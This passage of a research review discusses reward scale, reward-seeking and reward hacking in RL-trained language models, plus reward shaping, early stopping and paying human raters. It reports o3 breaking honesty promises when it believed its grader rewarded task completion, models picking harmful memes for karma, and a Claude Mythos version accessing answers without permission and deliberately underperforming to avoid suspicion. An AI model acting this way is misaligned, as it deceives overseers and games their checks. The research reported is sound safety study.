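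| Adding aggressive wording to the elimination rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to +11.1 |

Only the elimination rule had a clear effect, but each version included only about 100 decisions, so the experiment may have missed moderate effects in the other versions. The difference between the effects of the elimination rule and the doubled target could also be due to chance. Doubling the target raises the requirement without increasing the reward, so it doesn't test the effect of a larger reward.

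Concern for their own survival can't be the main reason the models made harmful choices. When the researchers kept the pressure but had the models advise a client instead of investing for themselves, harmful choices rose by a further 9.1 points on average. The elimination rule may simply have led the models to put karma above everything else, whoever was earning it.

The best harmful meme for an event also earned, on average, about half as much karma as the best funny one, because a moderator removed 30% of harmful memes and each removal lost the model karma. The models' instructions included a warning that harmful memes might be removed, but not the exact odds. When Sakib and colleagues told the models that the chance of removal was 50%, they chose harmful memes no less often.

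Under pressure, six of the ten models gained less karma than before, and four gained more. GPT-5.1's gain fell from 351% of its starting karma to 55%, while a small Gemma model's rose from 166% to 421%. These results are too mixed to show a general decline, though GPT-5.1's fall looks like a case of high stakes harming performance. The models seem to have mistakenly expected provocative memes to earn more karma, and pressure made them act on that mistake more often, which would not be choking.

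### Does training make reward a goal?

The money and karma in these prompts played no part in the models' training. A model might react more strongly to the kind of reward used in its training, if it has learned to pursue that reward.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward is unlikely to become a trained system's main goal. Suppose an engineer trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. It doesn't strengthen a desire for button presses unless the robot was already acting to get them. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may still have no reason to press it.

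One objection is that training selects policies that get a lot of reward, so it should produce policies whose goal is reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their goal. Selection for reward also favours policies that pursue anything that reliably accompanies it. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a red object, a policy that seeks red objects will do as well in training as one that seeks reward.

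Critics respond that the reward seldom matches the intended task so well. Suppose a model is rewarded when the programs it writes pass a set of tests, but the tests miss an important case. A policy that works out what the tests check can earn as much reward with less work as one that tries to solve the whole problem, and it can earn more when the problem is too hard to solve properly. Training will then favour policies that attend to the tests. A policy has to try this approach occasionally before training can reinforce it, but that is quite likely for a language model, which has usually been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged not having analysed systems that start out as language models.

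A model that exploits a gap in the tests isn't necessarily a "reward optimizer". By Turner's definition, a reward optimizer would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. A model that cheats may instead have learned a trick that used to work, without representing the grader at all.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

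A model that follows its grader behaves just like one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy read that the program grading its work rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy read the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

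The researchers kept these claims out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or realise it was being tested. Promising a model $1,000 in a prompt has the same weakness.

They applied the method to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

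| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The late version usually did what it believed the grader would reward, either breaking the promise or giving up the task, even though both went against what it believed the leadership wanted.

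Another experiment makes it less likely that the late version had simply absorbed the documents better. Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs about who preferred which coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results of 14 coding tests. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users or the leadership. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against the leadership. Better absorption of the documents should have strengthened its response in those conflicts too. However, the trend varied between tests, and all the versions came from a single training run.

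The method also gave sensible results when the researchers knew what to expect. They trained three copies of the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. In a version of the model trained to cheat on tests, the belief about the grader shifted behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the original model.

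These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes its grader rewards. They don't fully answer Turner, because a model might satisfy the grader as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The researchers' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both. The experiments also changed the model's beliefs about which behaviour earns a reward, but didn't give it a chance to increase the reward signal directly.

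### Why varied training may encourage reward-seeking

Turner's essay also suggested how a system might come to care about reward after all. If training covers many kinds of task, thinking about reward could help with all of them, while a more specific habit helps with only a few. For example, if 1,000 training updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind is reinforced at most 10 times, but working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced up to 1,000 times.

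*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking that starts out very rare can still dominate after training if the training tasks are varied enough, and the rarer it is at first, the more varied they must be. This prediction still needs to be tested in real systems, but it fits the trend in o3. It also suggests that training on a wider range of tasks, an obvious remedy for narrow tricks, may remove those tricks but encourage a more general habit of pleasing the grader.

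### What thinking about the grader does to performance

There is now some evidence that models form the kind of advance representation that choking would require, but in the clearest case it helped the model score well. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found internal activity related to the grader in Claude Fable 5, even when the model's written reasoning didn't mention a grader. When the researchers counteracted this activity, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. If the representation had been disrupting the model's work, as worry disrupts mental arithmetic, the reward should have risen.

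A model can also do worse on purpose. In another case that Højmark and colleagues cite, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Thinking about the evaluation lowered its performance, but this was not choking, because the model was trying to avoid detection.

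The experiments on o3 changed what the grader supposedly rewards but not the size of the reward. Training may give a model very little information about the size of its rewards, because methods such as GRPO remove their overall scale before updating the policy. But the model can learn from human writing that $1,000 is worth far more than 50 cents. Its response to a sum of money in a prompt may therefore poorly predict its response to a larger reward in training.

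## Choosing and testing the size of a reward

When rewards are too large, dividing them all by ten shrinks the difference in reward between bad and decent answers by the same factor as the difference between good and suspiciously high-scoring ones. Engineers usually want to shrink only the differences at the top of the scale, where the policy is most likely to be exploiting a flaw in the proxy.

### Rewards that level off

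Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off below a fixed maximum. If *r* is the reward model's score for the policy's answer and *r*ref is its score for an answer from the starting policy, the reward is

1/(1 + e^−(*r* − *r*ref))

Reward models use the same formula to predict which of two answers people will prefer, so this reward is the predicted chance that people would prefer the new answer to the old one. An answer that scores the same as the old one gets a reward of 0.5. Answers that score two, four and six points higher get 0.88, 0.982 and 0.998. The first two points of improvement add 0.38 to the reward, but the two points from four to six add only 0.016.

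Fu and colleagues tested this by training a language model with 2 billion parameters for one pass through the training data, using PPO, a method that relies on a critic. Another language model then acted as judge, comparing the trained model's answers with the starting model's on a standard set of questions. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers, adjusted for length.

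| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score standardized by its running average and spread | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to within one spread of its running average | 0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Levelling-off formula | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits moved with the running average. That average rose as the policy's scores rose, so the policy could always gain more reward. Standardizing has the same weakness. It keeps rewards at a convenient size for training, but a policy can still get more reward by exploiting the proxy further.

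The win rate of the best version saved during training improved much less. Limiting the reward mainly gave the researchers more time to stop training before performance degraded.

The formula also shrinks all the rewards, so some of the benefit may have come from giving the KL penalty more relative weight. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty's coefficient, β, from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. A fairer comparison would include raw scores multiplied by a small constant.

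Levelling off also does not remove the incentive to chase very high scores. The main experiment used a β of only 0.005. At that value, the exponential formula implies that a gap of 0.016 makes the ideal policy about 22 times as likely to choose the higher-scoring of two otherwise equally likely answers. The limit seems to have worked by slowing training and steadying the critic, rather than by making the ideal policy safe.

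The formula helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on raw scores, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. With the formula, it ended at about 62%. A Qwen model did slightly better with raw scores than with the formula, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the formula's benefit elsewhere comes from a steadier critic. GRPO's arithmetic may also reduce the benefit, because dividing by the spread of a group's rewards enlarges the small differences that the formula has flattened.

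An engineer also has to decide where the reward should level off. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) sets this level for image and video generators using the scores of real examples that have the desired quality. Below that level, the reward rises almost one-for-one with the score. Above it, further increases in the score add less and less reward, approaching zero. Unlike the formula above, this one preserves the differences between very bad results.

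### What a limit hides

Whether a limit helps depends on how well the proxy ranks the best answers. Suppose a proxy ranks every answer correctly except those in the best tenth, whose order it reverses. A policy that fully optimizes this proxy gives answers at the 90th percentile of true quality. If the reward instead treats the whole top tenth as equal, the policy can choose among those answers at random and average the 95th percentile. If the proxy had ranked the top tenth correctly, full optimization would have reached the 100th percentile, and the limit would have lowered average quality by five percentile points instead of raising it by five.

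Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Chasing the Tail* that the proxy's mistakes about the best answers matter most, because the exponential formula gives high-scoring answers most of the weight. They therefore tried to make the proxy more accurate for the best answers instead of limiting it. They had a language model write rubrics, then revise them by looking for differences between pairs of excellent answers. The revision raised the rubrics' accuracy at picking the better of two strong answers from 40.3% to 47.9%, with ties counted as mistakes. In medicine, it also raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4% and delayed overoptimization.

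In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a simple cap that treats all rewards above a certain level as equal. They left the language model unchanged and used a reward model to steer its choice of words. With one steering method, steering raised the average score from 2.95 to 3.10 without the cap, but only to 2.96 with it. With another method, adding the cap raised the score slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29.

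Rewards can also be too small to outweigh the starting policy's tendencies. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values the neutral answer one point more. With β = 1, using that one-point gap as the reward raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%. A three-point gap raises it to 69%.

They prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum, the best scheme for the user gives the maximum to every answer above a quality threshold and nothing to the rest. The threshold is the average quality that the resulting policy delivers, because making an answer more likely raises the average only if that answer is better than average. The proof assumes that the scores measure what the user wants. In practice, a tiny scoring error could decide whether an answer near the threshold earns the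 whole reward or nothing, so the researchers replaced the abrupt step with a gradual one. With this smooth step placed separately for each question, the two steering methods scored 3.37 and 3.40.

Designers can also remove small differences in reward along the whole scale. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) groups answers with nearly equal scores and gives each group one reward. In one example, a reward model gave slightly higher scores to answers full of hedging. A language model trained on the raw scores hedged excessively, while one trained on the grouped scores gave a sensible answer. The groups must be narrow enough to preserve real differences, and in the paper, grouping sometimes made the reward model less accurate.

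### Stopping before the true score falls

Since a limit mostly delays the damage, engineers still need to know when to stop training. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the training reward levels off, which requires no extra measurements. In their experiments, the win rate was still high at that point. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that true quality may start to fall while the proxy reward is still rising. This happened in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where the weaker judge's score kept rising long after the stronger judge's had peaked.

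A safer method is to measure the true objective, or the best available substitute, at regular intervals on questions not used in training, then keep the version of the model that scored highest. The runs by Yang and colleagues show how much performance this can preserve. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for models trained in the ordinary way.

| Model size | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 |
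|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.3% | 34.4% | 19.8% | 16.3% |
| 4 billion | 63.2% | 41.6% | 27.9% | 23.2% |
| 8 billion | 67.5% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 28.2% |

For the largest model on science questions, keeping the best version would have preserved 17 points, while ignoring half of the rubric's criteria at each step gained only 7. The peak scores are slightly inflated because the highest of 30 measurements is partly due to luck. An engineer should therefore report the chosen version's score on a new set of questions.

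*EvalStop* (2026) compares stopping rules in a simulation that mixes healthy training runs with overoptimized ones. A rule based on separate test scores stopped only 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimized. Stopping every run at a fixed point caused far too many false alarms, while waiting for the training loss to level off caught only about half as many of the overoptimized runs. The rule has not been tested on real training records. In real training of a 7-billion-parameter model, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found that stopping when an automatic detector flagged a problem worked better than adding a KL penalty.

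Sometimes nobody can measure the true objective during training. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a rule for this case that requires only a limit on how wrong the proxy might be. They treat each reward as a list of numbers, one for each action in each situation, and measure the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. At an angle of zero, the two rank all policies identically. Training should stop when

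gain in proxy reward / change in behaviour < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

Early in training, a small change in behaviour usually brings a large gain. Later gains require bigger changes, and eventually the gain is so small that the true reward might be falling. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both the gain and the threshold for stopping by ten, so training stops at the same point.

In small simulated worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but using it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. The loss is this large because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle might start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If the engineer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

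### A test for the cause

When a larger reward makes a trained system worse, the remedy depends on the cause. An engineer can narrow down the cause by training with all rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, first with β fixed and then with β multiplied by the same factor. Scaling both leaves the best policy unchanged, so any remaining difference must come from the learning process. Other terms in the objective, such as an exploration bonus or a length penalty, have to be scaled too, or the best policy may change.

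| Tenfold rewards, β fixed | Tenfold rewards, tenfold β | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score rises, true score falls | Little change | Reward outweighs the penalty | Smaller rewards, a larger β or a better proxy |
| Both scores fall or swing wildly | Much the same | Steps too long, or a failing critic | A lower learning rate or normalized rewards |
| No change | Policy stays closer to its starting point | The method already cancels reward scale | Vary β instead |

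These comparisons are with the unscaled runs, which may already be overoptimized. If the true score falls while the proxy rises at every scale, the engineer needs a better proxy or an earlier stop. It also helps to plot the true score against the KL divergence instead of the number of steps. If runs at different scales follow the same curve, the larger reward has only moved the policy further along that curve.

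If the larger reward still harms performance when β is scaled too, the engineer can repeat the tenfold runs with a tenth of the learning rate. If performance recovers, that suggests the steps were too long. If it doesn't, the cause may be something else, such as the poor exploration that Nguyen and colleagues found in their puzzle-solving experiments.

To test whether one part of a reward dominates, an engineer should change only that part's weight, including setting it to zero, and record every part's score separately. Changing two weights at once, as Qian and colleagues did in their abrupt schedule, makes the result hard to interpret. With GRPO, a weight can cancel out within a group, so seeing no change in the results doesn't prove that the part is harmless.

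All these tests require a measure of true performance that the training program never uses as a reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trains models on arithmetic puzzles with an exploitable reward and withholds the true one for evaluation. When models began to exploit the reward, their performance on the real task got worse. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the start of exploitation to the point where the proxy score diverges from the clean score and a known shortcut becomes common among the highest-scoring answers. Checking for the shortcut helps because a gap between the two scores could also mean that one judge is more lenient.

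Each setting needs several runs with different random seeds. *SimHack* (2026) found that a model's initial tendency to exploit its reward is not enough to predict when exploitation will start, which also depends on the training settings and on chance. If one run in ten fails at a given scale, five runs will miss the failure 59% of the time, and it takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing it. Testing five settings with five seeds each already takes 25 runs, so developers of large models may have to run the test on a smaller one and hope the result carries over.

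The most thorough recent sweep of reward scale is in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), which tested four versions of a learning system at seven scales in three small environments, with 12 seeds for each combination, or 1,008 runs in all. It counts a scale as usable if the average of the middle half of the runs reaches a threshold, and it gives results for three thresholds because the usable range depends on that choice. The sweep did not scale a KL penalty along with the rewards, so its results can't distinguish between the two causes in the table.

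A sweep over reward sizes may also show little difference in performance. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) compared four ways of setting the size of a reward and found that performance hardly changed. An engineer who gets this result can leave the scale alone and work on what the reward measures.

### Paying the people who judge

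Many reward models learn from the judgements of paid raters. The evidence about human incentives applies directly to these raters, and if their pay leads them to work carelessly, the reward model is trained on their careless judgements.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested how pay affects the quality of work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Everyone earned a base payment of $0.50, and some could also earn a $1 bonus for good work. The tasks included finding 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article.

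| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of the $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Comparing pairs of pictures | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | More correct answers |
| Copying out handwriting | No | No clear effect |
| Writing down accented speech | No | No clear effect |

People already copied 95.2% of the handwriting correctly, so they had little room to improve. Accuracy was only 75.4% for the recordings, but offering a dollar would not have helped people understand words they couldn't make out. The same limit applied to the huge bonus in Nairobi. For judgements that require expertise, choosing or training raters may therefore improve accuracy more than paying bonuses. Ho and colleagues suggest a pilot at a fixed rate of pay to see whether people who take longer do better.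 This is only a rough guide, because slower workers may also be more conscientious.

An offer of five cents for finding most of the mistakes had no effect. Across bonuses from nothing to $1, people found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar (p = 0.002), but most of the improvement came by 50 cents. In Mason and Watts's experiment, higher pay led people to complete more tasks but had no clear effect on quality. Ming Yin and colleagues also found no effect of bonus size on quality when the bonus stayed the same. When the bonus changed between two similar tasks, however, quality rose or fell with it, so people seem to judge a payment against what they have just been earning.

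Whether to make payment depend on quality is a separate choice from how much to pay. In the proofreading task, paying everyone an extra dollar improved results as much as offering a dollar that people had to earn, but it cost $1.50 a person in total, compared with $0.97 for the conditional bonus. In the picture task, the conditional bonus worked better than the same sum paid to everyone.

Workers probably didn't see even the unconditional payment as fully guaranteed, because a client on the site can reject poor work and pay nothing. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found a single mistake, people without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. Higher pay may therefore improve quality partly because people have more to lose if the client rejects their work.

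Small payments can also work if the condition for earning them is well chosen. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarises an experiment by Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen comparing many ways to motivate raters. The two best schemes added almost half a correct answer to an average of 2.08. One penalised people for disagreeing with other raters. The other, Bayesian Truth Serum, generally rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Gneezy warns in *Experimental methods* that complicated schemes can confuse participants and produce worse results than simply asking. When the question is which answer a person prefers, a penalty for disagreement also encourages raters to guess the majority view, so the reward model never learns about the minority's.

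A more direct method is to hide check questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and base a bonus on how well the rater answers them. Suppose a careful rater gets 80% of these questions right and one who guesses gets 50%. The table shows how much more a rater can expect to earn from a $1 bonus by being careful instead of guessing.

| Check questions | Correct answers needed | Chance if careful | Chance if guessing | Average gain from care |
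|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 74% | 19% | $0.55 |
| 10 | 8 | 68% | 5% | $0.62 |
| 40 | 26 | 99% | 4% | $0.95 |

Adding check questions makes the same one-dollar bonus a stronger incentive because luck matters less. It also makes a careful rater less likely to miss the bonus, which happens about a third of the time with ten questions. The pass mark also matters. In the proofreading experiment, bonuses for finding 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found improved the results, but a bonus for finding all of them had no clear effect, perhaps because some people gave up.

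Check questions can measure only part of a rater's job because they need agreed answers, which makes them better at detecting inattention than poor taste. Raters who learn to recognise them can also save their effort for those questions. In the speech task, workers knew that half of their recordings would be checked against correct transcripts, but not which half. The bonus still didn't help, because the difficulty was in understanding the words.
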